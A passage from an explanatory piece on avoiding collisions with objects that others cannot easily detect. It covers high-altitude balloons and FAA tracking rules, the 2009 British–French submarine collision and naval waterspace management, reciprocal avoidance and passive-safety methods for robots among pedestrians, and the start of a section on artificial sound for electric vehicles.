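The third change makes avoidance one-sided, with the balloon moving out of the aircraft's way. WindBorne's computers on the ground compare the balloons' positions with those of aircraft, compute new flight plans and send them to the balloons by satellite. Relying on ADS-B makes more sense here than it does for a delivery drone, because US rules require aircraft above 18,000 feet to broadcast their positions. The main difficulty is that the balloon moves slowly. The NTSB's times also suggest that the balloon reported only about every seven minutes. If new instructions arrive no more often than that, a jet could come more than 50 nautical miles closer before the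 balloon began to move.

The system therefore has to act perhaps ten minutes ahead, when the jet is still almost 80 nautical miles away. It can do this because airliners in cruise mostly follow planned routes at steady altitudes. This is closer to what ICAO calls separation than to collision avoidance, and the balloon still cannot dodge a jet at the last second. On 20 November 2025, WindBorne said it could already detect conflicts but was still testing the avoidance software.

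WindBorne counts one collision in more than 4,000 launches. A single event gives only a rough idea of the rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from one in about 700 launches to one in about 160,000.

### The US committee on balloon rules

The *Seeing Objects at Altitude Regularly Act* (2023), a U.S. Senate bill by Senators Kelly and Budd, would have given controllers, aircraft and other airspace users access to the position of any free balloon flying at 10,000 feet or higher, with or without people aboard. If the FAA had not proposed a rule within two years, operators would have needed transponders in the meantime.

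A 2024 law then required the FAA to study a tracking standard. In the committee's charter, the FAA asked for signals that controllers could receive but did not mention pilots. It also asked which rules would have to change to require tracking on all high-altitude balloons.

The committee recommended transponders only for heavy balloons, which account for 810 of the roughly 78,000 uncrewed balloon flights in the United States each year, or about 1%. A transponder would make a heavy balloon visible on controllers' screens and to an airliner's collision-avoidance system (TCAS).

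The committee concluded that a transponder might do more harm than good on a light balloon. A transponder with its antenna, wiring and batteries would add five to eight pounds and cost $4,500 to $7,000. Most light balloons carry radiosondes, small weather sensors that weigh less than 3.5 ounces. The US National Weather Service spends about $425 on each flight and does not usually recover the sensor. At the lower price, transponders for all 73,000 radiosonde flights each year would cost almost $330 million, compared with about $31 million for the flights themselves.

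The committee instead wanted light-balloon operators to notify the FAA before each launch, and controllers to have access to tracking data from outside the FAA. It estimated that public websites can already locate 97% of light balloons. Commercial operators could volunteer their own data. These measures would help with many balloons, but WindBorne was already filing launch notices and sharing live positions before the collision. To prevent a similar collision, the FAA would have to build the data into controllers' routine work, which the committee recommended only "as able".

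Eleven of the committee's 12 voting organisations accepted the report as written. The twelfth, Airlines for America, also agreed but added a comment about educating hobbyists. Nobody dissented over cost or weight. The voters included WindBorne, two other balloon companies, and groups representing airline pilots and air traffic controllers, who have no obvious interest in keeping balloons cheap.

Opposition came from outside the committee. An earlier FAA committee had recommended in 2017 that balloons carry tracking equipment suited to their airspace, and that schools and universities get help with this. uAvionix wants balloons in high-altitude airspace to meet the same equipment rules as crewed aircraft. It sells a 50-gram transponder for $4,800, according to AIN's *WindBorne Weather Balloon Payload Impacts United Airlines Boeing 737 Max* (2025). This weight does not necessarily conflict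 with the committee's figure, which covers the whole installation rather than the unit alone. The batteries and antenna may matter more than the transponder.

### The evidence behind the exemption

The committee supported its view with 368 relevant safety reports from 2012 to 2024, including 19 of balloons striking aircraft. Two of the 19 mentioned possible damage, one to a windshield seal and one involving an engine that the pilot had to restart. The committee nevertheless wrote that it had found no damage attributable to an uncrewed free balloon. Pilots often couldn't tell whether they had hit a balloon or a drone, so the reports do not show that balloons were harmless.

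Commercial balloons make only about 4% of flights, but their share of the time spent at airliner heights could be much larger. A radiosonde that climbs at 1,000 feet per minute and comes down slightly faster spends less than 20 minutes between 30,000 and 40,000 feet. WindBorne's balloon had been floating at the jet's cruising height for at least an hour, more than three times as long.

The weight argument is also weaker for these balloons. As a rough test, suppose the harm from a collision is proportional to the payload's weight. A transponder is then worth carrying if it reduces the number of collisions by a larger factor than it increases the weight.

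| Balloon | Weight now | Weight with a five-pound transponder | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiosonde | 3.5 ounces | 5.2 pounds | 24 times |
| WindBorne's balloon | 2.4 pounds | 7.4 pounds | 3 times |

Katz and colleagues cite an eightfold cut in risk from TCAS on one aircraft. If the same cut applies when a jet meets a balloon with a transponder, the transponder passes the test on WindBorne's balloon but not on a radiosonde. This suggests that the rules should consider both a balloon's weight and how long it stays at airliner heights.

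The test doesn't account for the possibility that damage rises sharply once an object is too heavy for the windshield to stop. A 7.4-pound payload is well above the four pounds in the bird standard. If packed as a single unit, it would also put the balloon in the heavy class. A lighter installation would avoid both problems.

Better evidence on impacts would help settle the question. The 2017 committee asked the FAA to study which payload weights, balloon sizes and densities are acceptably safe. The 2025 committee advised against the study because it saw no evidence that the existing limits had caused a safety problem. It met again after the United collision but chose to keep its recommendations and wait for the NTSB's analysis, offering to reconsider them if needed.

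## Submarines that cannot detect each other

WindBorne wanted controllers to know where its balloons were, but navies go to great lengths to make their submarines hard to detect. A submarine on a secret patrol can't carry a beacon or announce its route, and other submarines may be just as quiet. In February 2009 a British and a French submarine, both armed with nuclear missiles, collided in the Atlantic.

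### The collision in the Atlantic

The British submarine HMS Vanguard and the French submarine Le Triomphant collided underwater on the night of 3 to 4 February 2009. Each carries up to 16 missiles and patrols in secret so that an enemy cannot destroy all of its country's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack.

On 6 February the French defence ministry announced that Le Triomphant had hit a submerged object, possibly a shipping container. Ten days later, after British press reports, both navies confirmed the collision. AFP's *British, French nuclear subs collide in Atlantic* (2009) quotes the head of the Royal Navy, Admiral Sir Jonathon Band, saying that the submarines "came into contact at very low speed", without injuries or any risk to nuclear safety. A French navy spokesman called it the first such incident in more than 400 French patrols. Neither man gave the depth, the position or a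 figure for the speed.

The collision destroyed the fibreglass dome over Le Triomphant's bow sonar, according to Milmo (2009) in *So, Admiral, what have you got to say about the nuclear submarine*. Witnesses saw dents and scrapes on Vanguard's hull. Both submarines returned to port under their own power, and Vanguard was back in service by June.

Active sonar finds other submarines by sending out a pulse of sound and picking up the echo, but the pulse also reveals the sender to anyone listening. Crews on secret patrols therefore use passive sonar, which only listens, so it can't detect a vessel that makes too little noise. Both submarines had quiet machinery and sound-absorbing tiles on their hulls, and both were moving slowly. The French defence minister, Hervé Morin, said they "make less noise than a shrimp", according to SHINE's *Collision of silent subs to get countries talking*.

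Morin denied a cover-up and said that the two countries could exchange information only once Vanguard had returned to base. Vanguard arrived on 14 February, two days before the announcement, which is consistent with his explanation. But the container story damaged trust. The French deputy Jacques Remiller later cited it in *Question écrite n° 74337* when questioning official answers about the Bugaled Breizh, a French trawler that sank off Cornwall in 2004. Many people suspected that a submarine had dragged the trawler under.

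### How navies reserve water

Navies keep their own submarines apart by reserving a block of water for one submarine for a set time, much as a lock on a shared file reserves it for one program. They call this "waterspace management" and its purpose "prevention of mutual interference". The block may be a fixed area, a band of depth, or a "moving haven" that travels along the submarine's planned route. Shephard Media's *How complete is your Recognised Maritime Picture?* describes the moving haven in an account of planning software.

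NATO's *AJP-3.1*, its doctrine for operations at sea, makes a "submarine operating authority" responsible for allocating water. A separate advisory authority looks for conflicts between submarines that answer to different operating authorities. Canadian naval testimony on openparliament.ca, a site that publishes parliamentary debates, compares the operating authorities to a referee and the advisory authority to an independent clearing house.

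The inquest into two of the five deaths on the Bugaled Breizh produced an unusually detailed public account of the system. Lickley (2021), in *Inquests into the Deaths of Yves Marie Gloaguen and Pascal Le Floch*, summarises evidence from Commander Daniel Simmonds, who runs Britain's daily submarine operations. For a British exercise area, the process has four steps:

1. The submarine asks the area's manager for water.
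2. It then asks the operating authority for a "Subnote", an order that states its route, its timings and where it may dive.
3. The authority compares the request with all other Subnotes and refuses it if there is a conflict.
4. The navy broadcasts the planned submarine activity to fishing vessels.

A captain may not dive without a Subnote. Simmonds identified three submarines at sea in the region when the trawler sank:

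| Submarine | Distance from the trawler (nautical miles) | What it was doing |
|---|---|---|
| Dolfijn (Dutch) | 11 | Travelling on the surface to its diving area |
| U22 (German) | 43 | On the surface in its own area |
| HMS Torbay (British) | 107 | Dived at 60 metres in its own area |

Lickley ruled out a submarine as the cause of the sinking. The submarines' logs, signals and orders were consistent with one another, but most of this evidence came from navies, and outsiders could check only part of it. A British admiral testified that no submarine from a non-allied country had been within 50 miles, but would not say in open court how the navy knew.

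### At the edge of an area

The Dolfijn sailed about 500 nautical miles from the Netherlands on the surface because its Subnote allowed it to dive only in its assigned areas, the nearest of which was 22 miles west of where the trawler sank. Other vessels could see it or detect it by radar while it was surfaced, and the ordinary collision rules applied. Those rules do not help two dived submarines that do not know they share the same water. Commander Dermot Mulholland told Canada's parliament that no procedure exists for that situation.

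Neighbouring areas also need a gap between them. Satellite navigation signals do not reach a submerged submarine, so its estimate of its own position gradually gets less accurate. If each of two submarines could be two nautical miles from where its crew believes it is, their areas need to be at least four nautical miles apart.

A submarine in a moving haven can leave its reserved water by stopping. If it stops at the centre of a haven that is 20 nautical miles long and moving at eight knots, the back edge passes it after 75 minutes.

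Hydro International's *The Prevention of Mutual Interference Within the Subsea Littoral* notes that submarine authorities typically work from advance notice instead of resolving conflicts as they develop. An air traffic controller with radar can see an aircraft stray and warn its pilot, but a submarine authority mostly knows only where submarines are meant to be. If a submarine strays without its crew realising, the authority may not find out in time to prevent a collision.

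### How likely is a chance collision?

Defence sources told Milmo that the 2009 collision was an "infinitesimal" coincidence. A simple model gives an idea of the odds. If two submarines wander at random through the same area, then

expected collisions per year = v × w × p × T ÷ A

Here v is their relative speed, w is the sweep width (how close their paths must come for the hulls to touch), p is the chance that their depths overlap, T is the number of seconds in a year and A is the area.

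Take a relative speed of 2 metres per second, about what two submarines would have if each moved at three knots in a random direction. Let the sweep width be 150 metres, roughly the length of one submarine, and the chance of overlapping depths be one in ten. That chance would be about right if each hull were 12 metres high and each submarine kept to a random depth within a 240-metre band. In an area of 100,000 square kilometres, the formula gives

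2 × 150 × 0.1 × 31,600,000 ÷ 100,000,000,000 = 0.0095

This is about one collision per century. The rate is inversely proportional to the area and proportional to the number of pairs of submarines, so it rises quickly as submarines are added.

| Submarines | Pairs | Area (square kilometres) | Average time between collisions (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,060 |
| 2 | 1 | 100,000 | 106 |
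| 2 | 1 | 10,000 | 11 |
| 4 | 6 | 100,000 | 18 |
| 10 | 45 | 100,000 | 2.3 |

If one British and one French submarine had continuously shared 100,000 square kilometres since France began its patrols in 1971, the chance of at least one collision by 2009 would have been about 30%. With a million square kilometres, it would have been about 3.5%. Neither chance is negligible, though the true area is secret and the model is crude.

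Milmo reports that nuclear-armed submarines tend to gather in the same "nesting grounds", deep and quiet waters within range of their targets. If each of the two submarines spent half its time in the same 10,000 square kilometres and the other half in the remaining 90,000, they would collide about once every 38 years, compared with once every 106 years if they moved at random across the whole area.

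Assigned areas remove this risk only if both submarines stay inside them. Suppose an authority splits the 100,000 square kilometres in half and gives one half to each submarine. The expected number of collisions is zero if both keep to their halves, but if one strays into the other's half 5% of the time, the rate is a tenth of its original value, or one collision in about 1,060 years.

The split also does not prevent collisions with a submarine from a country outside the arrangement. A third submarine roaming the whole area could hit either of the other two, at a combined rate of about one collision every 53 years. A Canadian vice-admiral likewise said in testimony on openparliament.ca that reserved water assures a crew only that no other friendly submarine is there.

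### Why allies may keep their areas secret

Someone has to know roughly where a submarine will be to reserve water for it. This is a minor drawback for a submarine on exercise but a serious one for a submarine that carries nuclear missiles, because the purpose of its patrol is to stay hidden.

Accounts differ on what Britain and France shared before the collision. Milmo reports that NATO allies routinely exchange top-secret information about submarine deployments and that France was understood to take part. Ploughshares' *Secrecy may have caused nuclear-sub collision*, summarising a Time magazine report, cites NATO sources who said that France, Britain and the United States all withheld the locations of their nuclear-armed submarines. Hydro International attributes the collision partly to France's absence from NATO's waterspace system. France was a NATO member but stayed outside the alliance's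 military command until later in 2009.

These accounts are compatible if the allies exchanged information about most submarines but not about those on nuclear patrol. That would also explain how two allied submarines ended up in the same water. Stephen Saunders, the editor of *Jane's Fighting Ships*, told AFP that the root problem appeared to be procedural, because the submarines "should not have been in the same place at the same time".

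The case against sharing is that every extra person who knows a patrol area could leak it, and every message about it could be intercepted. The damage from a leak depends on how precise the information is. If a submarine could be anywhere in ten million square kilometres of ocean, an enemy who learned that it was in a particular 100,000 would have a hundredth of the area to search. Governments may also want a nuclear force that does not depend on an ally's discretion, especially in a crisis over which the allies disagree.

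But allies can avoid a collision without sharing anything so precise. If Britain and France divided those ten million square kilometres into two halves and each kept to one, their submarines could not meet. An enemy who learned of the split would still have five million square kilometres to search for each submarine. The main drawback is that each navy would lose the good hiding places in the other's half.

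A trusted clearing house could allow smaller patrol areas without showing either navy the other's plans, but it would have to assign the areas itself. If navies requested areas and it refused those already taken, each refusal would suggest that another submarine was there, and a navy could map the other's patrols by asking repeatedly.

A collision also does some of the damage that secrecy is meant to prevent. This collision took both submarines out of service for repairs and revealed that they had been in the same part of the ocean. Even a government that cares only about keeping its submarines hidden and ready therefore has reason to accept at least a coarse division of the ocean.

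Morin said after the collision that the two countries could "think about the patrol zones". In 2010 The Independent reported that President Sarkozy had suggested joint patrols and that Prime Minister Gordon Brown had rejected them. If the two navies took turns at sea, their submarines would rarely be out together. According to Bruxelles2's *What are the French and British really discussing?*, Morin denied later that year that patrols were under discussion at all. Neither government has announced an agreement on patrol areas, although a secret one is possible.

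### Fishing vessels and ships

Separating submarines from one another does not protect vessels on the surface. In 1990 HMS Trenchant, a submerged British submarine, snagged the net of the trawler Antares off the Scottish island of Arran, killing all four of the trawler's crew. A trawler's crew cannot detect a submerged submarine, so only the submarine's crew can avoid the net.

Britain's code of practice, the Royal Navy's *Fishing Vessel Avoidance* (2002), reflects this. Simmonds told the inquest that the navy accepts the main responsibility for safety and regards keeping dived submarines away from fishing as the best protection. Where submarines and fishing vessels have to share water, a submarine below periscope depth must stay at least 4,000 yards (about two nautical miles) from any possible fishing vessel, whether or not it seems to be fishing. The minimum is 1,500 yards in some situations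 nearer the surface. A submarine moving at eight knots towards a stationary trawler would take 15 minutes to cover the longer distance. The margin must also allow for the net trailing behind the trawler.

Fishing crews also receive warnings of planned submarine activity through regular broadcasts. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *Fishing vessels operating in submarine exercise areas* tells skippers what to do in these areas, particularly if they lose engine power. A drifting trawler cannot move out of the way, so the submarine's crew need to know about it.

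Sometimes another vessel signals on the submarine's behalf. In New Zealand, warships fly a flag signal when submarines may be submerged nearby, and other vessels should then keep well clear, according to LINZ's *Information Concerning Submarines* (2024). This suits exercises, where a warship is already present, but would reveal a secret patrol.

Simmonds knew of one snagged net but no collisions between submarines and fishing vessels since 2004. However, the Ministry of Defence's *Royal Navy statement* (2016) reports that in July 2016 HMS Ambush, submerged on a training exercise, had a glancing collision with a merchant ship off Gibraltar. This happened even though merchant ships are usually much easier to hear than submarines, so a crew that can detect another vessel may still fail to avoid it.

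### Underwater drones and gliders

NATO's doctrine treats military underwater drones like submarines, and the same authority manages the water for both. According to Hydro International, no national or international body oversees civilian movements underwater the way ICAO does for aviation. Navies and civilian operators rely mostly on informal agreements and one-off requests for information. The International Marine Contractors Association has a code of conduct for operating underwater drones safely.

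Civilian operators can warn ships through notices to mariners and radio broadcasts, often with an exclusion zone around the work. The zone is a cylinder that extends down from the surface with no depth limit. This is simple, but it keeps submarines out of water far below the equipment, where they could travel safely. A depth limit would open that water to them, provided the operator could guarantee that nothing would sink below the limit.

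Reserving an area for ocean gliders is harder because they stay at sea for weeks or months. A glider moves without a propeller by changing its buoyancy to sink and rise, while its wings turn some of that motion into slow forward travel. Like WindBorne's balloon, it cannot avoid anything fast. It is also small and quiet, and usually reports its position only when it surfaces.

The random-encounter formula can be used to roughly estimate the risk to submarines. Suppose 100 gliders share 100,000 square kilometres with one submarine moving at 1.5 metres per second. The sweep width is now about 15 metres, because a moving submarine hits small objects mostly with its bow, and the chance of overlapping depths is about one in 20. The submarine would hit a glider about once every 28 years, which is more often than the two submarines in the earlier example would collide. But a glider weighs tens of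 kilograms and a submarine thousands of tonnes, so the glider would probably suffer most of the damage.

Navies may worry more about what civilian equipment records. Hydro International describes researchers who placed acoustic buoys in waters where submarines were known to operate. The buoys could have been damaged, and could also have recorded the submarines' sounds. In a published exercise area, a navy can ask researchers to work elsewhere without revealing much. On a secret patrol, the same request would suggest where the submarine was going.

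## Robots among people who do not make way

Nobody reserves a pavement or a hospital corridor for one pedestrian, the way a navy can reserve a block of ocean for one submarine. People there avoid collisions by each stepping aside a little. Some robots use algorithms that copy this arrangement, so the robot does part of the avoiding and leaves the rest to whoever it meets. But a person who is reading a phone, carrying a box or coming round a corner may not notice a knee-high robot, and so will not step aside for it.

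### Velocity obstacles

A robot can calculate, from a person's position, velocity and size, which of its own velocities would lead to a collision. Roboticists call this set a velocity obstacle. In *Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles for Real-Time Multi-Agent Navigation*, van den Berg, Lin and Manocha describe how, in each planning cycle, the robot picks a velocity that lies outside the velocity obstacles of everything around it and points as directly as possible towards its goal.

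The geometry is easier to picture if the robot shrinks to a point and the person grows into a circle whose radius is the robot's radius plus the person's. The robot's velocity relative to the person is its own velocity minus the person's. The two will collide if a line drawn from the robot in the direction of this relative velocity crosses the circle. The directions that cross it form a cone, which widens as the two get closer.

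Suppose a robot and a person approach head-on at 1 metre per second each. They are 6 metres apart, and their combined radius is 0.8 metres. The relative velocity is 2 metres per second, pointing at the middle of the circle, and the edges of the cone are 7.7 degrees to either side. The smallest change in relative velocity that avoids contact, which roboticists write as u, takes it to the nearer edge. For a head-on approach,

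u = closing speed × combined radius ÷ distance = 2 × 0.8 ÷ 6 = 0.27 metres per second

Almost all of this change is sideways.

### Why each party makes half the change

If both parties treat each other as obstacles that will not react, each makes the whole course change needed to avoid a collision. They are then on course to pass with their centres about 1.6 metres apart, twice the distance needed. Each then finds its old course clear, because the other's change is enough by itself. If both return to their old courses, they are heading for a collision again, and the cycle repeats. Van den Berg and colleagues devised their method to stop this weaving.

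In their solution, each party averages its current velocity with the velocity that would avoid the collision without the other's help, so each makes half of the required change u, in opposite directions. They proved that the resulting paths are free of collisions and weaving, provided both parties follow the rule and pass on compatible sides.

Choosing the smallest change normally also determines which side the robot passes on. It doesn't in an exact head-on approach, because both edges of the cone are equally close. If the robot moves to its right and the person moves to their left by the same amount, their relative velocity does not change and they stay on a collision course. Pilots who meet head-on avoid this problem because the rules require both to turn right.

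A later version of the method, optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA), defines the rule directly in terms of u. It is still used, for instance as part of *RVC-NMPC* (2025), a method for fast-moving drones.

The method depends on the two shares adding up. In the example, the first round of changes gives these results:

| Robot's share of u | Person's share of u | Distance between centres when they pass (metres) | Result |
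|---|---|---|---|
| Half | Half | 0.8 | They just avoid contact |
| Half | None | 0.4 | They collide |
| All | None | 0.8 | They just avoid contact |
| All | All | 1.6 | They pass clear, unless both turn back |

In the second row, the robot has followed the rule correctly and still hits the person.

### What replanning repairs

A real robot replans every cycle. While it is still on a collision course, it calculates a new u and makes half of that change. If it starts each time from its current velocity, every cycle closes about half of the remaining gap, so the predicted passing distance goes from 0.4 metres to 0.6, then 0.7, then 0.75. After ten cycles it is within a millimetre of 0.8, and a small safety margin covers the rest. Ten cycles take half a second at 20 cycles a second, the rate used in *AVOCADO* (Martinez-Baselga, Sebastián and colleagues, 2024). This assumes that the robot can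 change its velocity almost instantly.

A robot that replans this fast does nearly all the avoiding, even with people who would have helped, because half a second is too short for most people to notice the robot and step aside. A robot that waits gives them time to do their share, but must adjust more sharply if they don't. If it makes its half of the adjustment at 6 metres, waits until 3 metres and sees that the person hasn't moved aside, the missing half takes a change of 0.27 metres per second, as much as the whole adjustment would have taken at 6 metres.

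Replanning also doesn't help when the robot has no free space to move into. With several people nearby, a change that avoids one may put the robot in the path of another. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues simulated a single robot among agents that avoided one another but ignored the robot. The robot collided when it used ORCA in both of their illustrated examples, one with agents crossing a circle and one with agents crossing a square.

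Some planners, including Martinez-Baselga's, measure each change from the robot's preferred course instead of its current one. A fixed share of half then stays at half however often the robot replans, so the planner has to change the share.

### Someone must be responsible for each pair

For any two parties on a collision course, the condition for avoiding contact is

robot's share of u + other party's share of u ≥ 1

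*Auction-Based Responsibility Allocation for Scalable Decentralized Safety Filters* (Autenrieb and Spiller, 2025) uses a simpler version, in which at least one robot in every pair at risk of colliding must take full responsibility for keeping the two apart. The robots decide which one by auction. Each calculates how far it would have to depart from its planned acceleration to prevent the collision, and the one with the smaller departure takes responsibility. A robot that would have to exceed its acceleration limit cannot win. If neither can prevent the collision alone, both act until one can.

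The auction reduces duplicated work. A group of 20 robots has 190 pairs, so if all the robots were close together and both members of each pair took responsibility, the group would have 380 tasks instead of 190. Autenrieb and Spiller simulated groups of three, eight and 20 robots in a space six metres square, and report that the robots stayed apart. The auction works only if the robots can exchange bids. Without a radio link, each robot plans as if its neighbour will carry on as before.

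In *Combinatorial Safety-Critical Coordination of Multi-Agent Systems via Mixed-Integer Responsibility Allocation* (2026), a central planner makes one robot in each pair responsible for avoiding a collision. A theorem shows that the robots never collide if certain conditions hold. One is that the responsible robot must not underestimate how hard its neighbour will accelerate towards it. This condition is useful for robots among people because it requires only a limit on how hard a person might accelerate towards the robot, and not the person's cooperation.

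*Capability-Aware Heterogeneous Control Barrier Functions for Decentralized Multi-Robot Safe Navigation* (2026) gives more of the work of avoiding a collision to whichever robot can do it with the least disruption, within what each can physically do. An equal split suits only robots that can manoeuvre equally well. By the same reasoning, a robot should do all the work of avoiding a person who has not noticed it, because that person can do nothing to avoid the robot.

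### Estimating what a person will do

People do not send bids, so a robot must estimate their share of the avoidance by watching them. Martinez-Baselga's robot compares how much the other party has changed its velocity with the change needed to avoid the collision. If someone keeps walking straight at the robot, the estimated share falls towards zero and the robot does the rest of the avoiding. The robot gives this evidence more weight as the collision gets closer.

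The robot's starting guess about how much the other agent will help avoid a collision matters because there is little time to correct it. In head-on simulations, a robot that began by expecting a lot of help collided with an agent that gave none. A robot that began by expecting almost no help avoided that agent, but collided with another robot running the same program and trying to cooperate. Starting from an even split worked in both cases. Assuming the worst is therefore sound when the other agent cannot detect the robot, but it can cause a collision with one that is able to detect it.

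In larger simulations with 10 to 25 robots and agents, this method reached the goal without a collision more often than the four planners it was compared with. However, the researchers made the robots a third faster than the agents so that the robots could escape. A delivery robot slower than the people around it has fewer ways to avoid a collision.

The researchers also ran 33 trials with three real robots and 19 people, up to three at a time, in a space six metres square. The people had no instructions on how to treat the robots. Some stepped aside and others did not, and the robots adapted to both. But the trials were easier than a crowded street, because everyone could see the robots and 12 fixed cameras tracked everyone's position.

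A robot could make a better first guess if it knew how people usually share the work of making way. Remy, Chang and Leung (2026), in *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions*, tried to learn this from five minutes of recorded driving at one intersection. Nobody can observe a driver's share directly, so they trained a model to find the shares that would best reproduce how the cars moved.

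| Way of predicting the next second | Average error (metres) | Predictions more than a metre out at some point |
|---|---|---|
| Every driver heads for their preferred speed | 0.41 | 49% |
| Learned shares (five versions) | 0.18 to 0.22 | 9% to 10% |
| Predicting the movement directly | 0.14 | 1% |

The shares explain much of what the drivers did. A model that ignores shares predicts the drivers' behavior better, but the shares have the advantage that people can interpret them. In one case, the first car to arrive at the intersection did little to accommodate the others, and later arrivals did more, as most drivers would expect. Remy and colleagues leave pedestrians to future work.

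The model assigns probabilities to a range of possible shares, which matters for safety because a robot that plans only for the average share can collide with people. Suppose 80% of people do half the avoiding and 20% never notice the robot. The average share is 0.4, so a robot that plans for the average makes 0.6 of the change. In the head-on example, it would be on course to pass the inattentive 20% with only 0.48 metres between centres, close enough to collide. To be safe with everyone, the robot has to plan for people who do none of the avoiding.

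### Inevitable collision states and passive safety

*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) describes an inevitable collision state as one that leads to a collision whichever path the robot takes. For example, a robot that moves at 1 metre per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs 0.25 metres to stop. If it is heading for a wall 0.2 metres away and cannot turn in time, it is already in such a state.

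A robot can stay out of these states near walls and furniture by always leaving itself room to stop. This is not enough among people, because they can walk into a stopped robot. In a narrow corridor, a slow robot may be unable to escape someone who walks towards it without looking, however early it detects them.

Many designers therefore settle for a weaker guarantee called passive safety, which means that the robot will be at rest if a collision occurs. *Minimally-intrusive Navigation in Dense Crowds with Integrated Macro and Micro-level Dynamics* (2023), for example, proposes it as a safeguard in case pedestrians do not behave as the robot predicted.

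Mitsch and colleagues worked out how much room this takes. For a robot moving at a steady speed, their condition becomes

distance > v² ÷ 2b + V × v ÷ b + t × (v + V)

Here v is the robot's speed, b is how hard it brakes, t is its reaction time and V is the highest speed at which anyone might approach. The first term is the robot's braking distance. The second is how far the other party travels while the robot brakes, and the third is how far both travel before the robot reacts. With the robot above, a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and people walking at up to 1.5 metres per second, the gap must be at least

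0.25 + 0.75 + 0.25 = 1.25 metres

The researchers used a computer program to prove that a robot obeying their full condition, which also allows for acceleration, is never moving when a collision happens. The proof lets people move in any way up to the speed limit V, so it holds even if nobody can detect the robot. A cyclist who exceeds V can still hit the robot while it is moving.

### Whether a stopped robot is safe

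Passive safety is more useful for deciding who is to blame than for preventing harm. A robot can satisfy it by braking to a halt just in front of a cyclist. Mitsch and colleagues point out that it allows a robot to "go kamikaze" by stopping where others can no longer avoid it.

Stopping reduces the force of a collision, but it helps least against fast traffic, because impact energy rises with the square of the closing speed. If a robot moving at 1 metre per second stops in front of someone walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second, the closing speed drops from 2.5 to 1.5 and the energy falls by 64%. The energy falls by 31% for a cyclist approaching at 5 metres per second, and by 14% for a car at 13 metres per second.

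A stopped robot may also be harder to notice, as hovering drones were for pilots in one daytime trial. This might not apply to pedestrians, who are much closer and have more time.

Mitsch and colleagues propose a stronger guarantee, passive friendly safety, which requires the robot to also leave the other party enough time and space to stop. The required distance therefore also includes how far the other party travels before reacting and while braking. The figures below assume a reaction time of one second and braking at 2 metres per second squared for the walker and 3 for the cyclist.

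| Other party | Gap for the robot to stop first (metres) | Gap for the other party to stop too (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| Walker at 1.5 metres per second | 1.25 | 3.3 |
| Cyclist at 5 metres per second | 3.4 | 12.5 |

The stronger guarantee suits a robot that others can see but may notice late, as when someone turns a corner without looking. It prevents a collision only if the other party tries to stop "when it sees the robot". The walker in the table needs about 2.1 metres to react and stop. If the robot is so low or so hidden by the crowd that the walker first notices it from one metre away, the walker will hit it wherever the robot has stopped, as will someone who never notices it.

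A third version, passive orientation safety, makes the robot responsible only for the area its sensors cover. Anyone who approaches from outside that area has to avoid the robot. This works on a road with marked lanes, where a driver can see the vehicle ahead. But if the robot cannot see behind itself and the person behind it has not noticed it, nobody is responsible for preventing a collision between them.

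A stopped robot can still limit the harm by moving away when someone hits it. *Full-Body Collision Detection and Reaction with Omnidirectional Mobile Platforms* (2015) describes being struck while motionless as one of the hardest cases for a robot. In its tests, a sliding 9-kilogram weight hit a stationary robot, which detected the contact and rolled about half a metre away. The designers had to limit the robot's speed as it moved off, because reacting too fast tipped it over. In a crowd, the robot would also need to check that nobody was standing in the space it was about to move into.

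Where a robot stops matters as much as whether it stops. Few people will walk into a robot that stops beside a wall or in a doorway recess, but if it is in the middle of a cycle lane, it may be safer for it to keep moving until it is out of the way.

### Robots that freeze in crowds

A robot that expects no help from anyone can find that every possible movement looks dangerous. It then stands still or takes a very long way round, which roboticists call the frozen-robot problem. The distances for passive safety give an idea of how quickly this happens. With a combined radius of 0.8 metres, the robot in the example needs 2.05 metres between its centre and the centre of the nearest person before it can travel at 1 metre per second. If people stand at random around it, the chance that nobody is too close is

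e^(−people per square metre × area of the ring between 0.8 metres and the required distance)

| Crowding | Chance that the robot can move at 1 metre per second | Chance that it can move at 0.3 metres per second |
|---|---|---|
| One person per 20 square metres | 57% | 87% |
| One person per 10 square metres | 33% | 76% |
| One person per 4 square metres | 6% | 51% |
| One person per 2 square metres | 0.4% | 26% |

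Slowing down is the simplest remedy. It reduces the required distance to 1.23 metres, so the robot can keep moving through a crowd where it could almost never travel at full speed. But the robot then takes more than three times as long to cover the same route, and is in people's way for that much longer.

Going around a crowd is not always possible or safe. In simulations by Martinez-Baselga and colleagues, two of the other planners avoided the crowded centre by going around it. The researchers note that this may be impossible in a space with walls. When the scene also contained other robots, these two planners collided with them on the way around.

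Roboticists who favour reciprocal methods reply that full caution is unrealistic because people do make room. Someone who sees a robot edging forward will usually let it through, so a robot that ignores this wastes space people would have given it. Mitsch and colleagues' proofs partly support this reply. They needed to assume only a speed limit for others to prove that a robot avoids causing collisions. But to prove that it can cross an intersection, they also had to assume that others keep moving and do not block the crossing for ever.

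The reply is weaker when people cannot detect the robot. They may still move out of its path by chance, but not on purpose. A robot that edges forward to claim space is relying on a signal that nobody receives. Estimating each person's share of the avoidance does not solve this either, since that share should be zero for anyone who has not noticed the robot, so the robot must return to full caution.

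Better knowledge of the surroundings is more useful, because the speed limit V in the formula can then be based on the people nearby instead of the fastest cyclist in the city. If the robot can see that everyone nearby is walking at 0.8 metres per second, the gap it needs at full speed falls from 1.25 metres to 0.83, but it then has to watch for anyone faster coming into range. Building managers can also prevent conflicts by giving robots their own lane or sending them out when corridors are empty. Where neither is practical, a robot can try to make people notice it, for example with a warning sound, so that they can help avoid a collision.

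## Artificial sound for quiet vehicles

Electric cars are the largest test of whether a warning sound can make up for a vehicle being hard to notice. Regulators require new electric cars to make artificial noise at low speed, and police records show how often electric cars hit pedestrians. The results matter for autonomous vehicles because most driverless taxis and pavement robots are electric.

### Why electric vehicles are hard to hear

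At higher speeds, most of a car's noise comes from its tyres and the wind, so electric and petrol cars sound much alike. At low speeds, more of the noise comes from the engine, so electric cars, which have no engine, are quieter. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, compared three electric or hybrid models that had no added sound with similar petrol cars in *Minimum Sound Requirements for Hybrid and Electric Vehicles* (2016).

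Outdoors, sound from a small source drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. A difference in loudness therefore corresponds to a ratio of distances:

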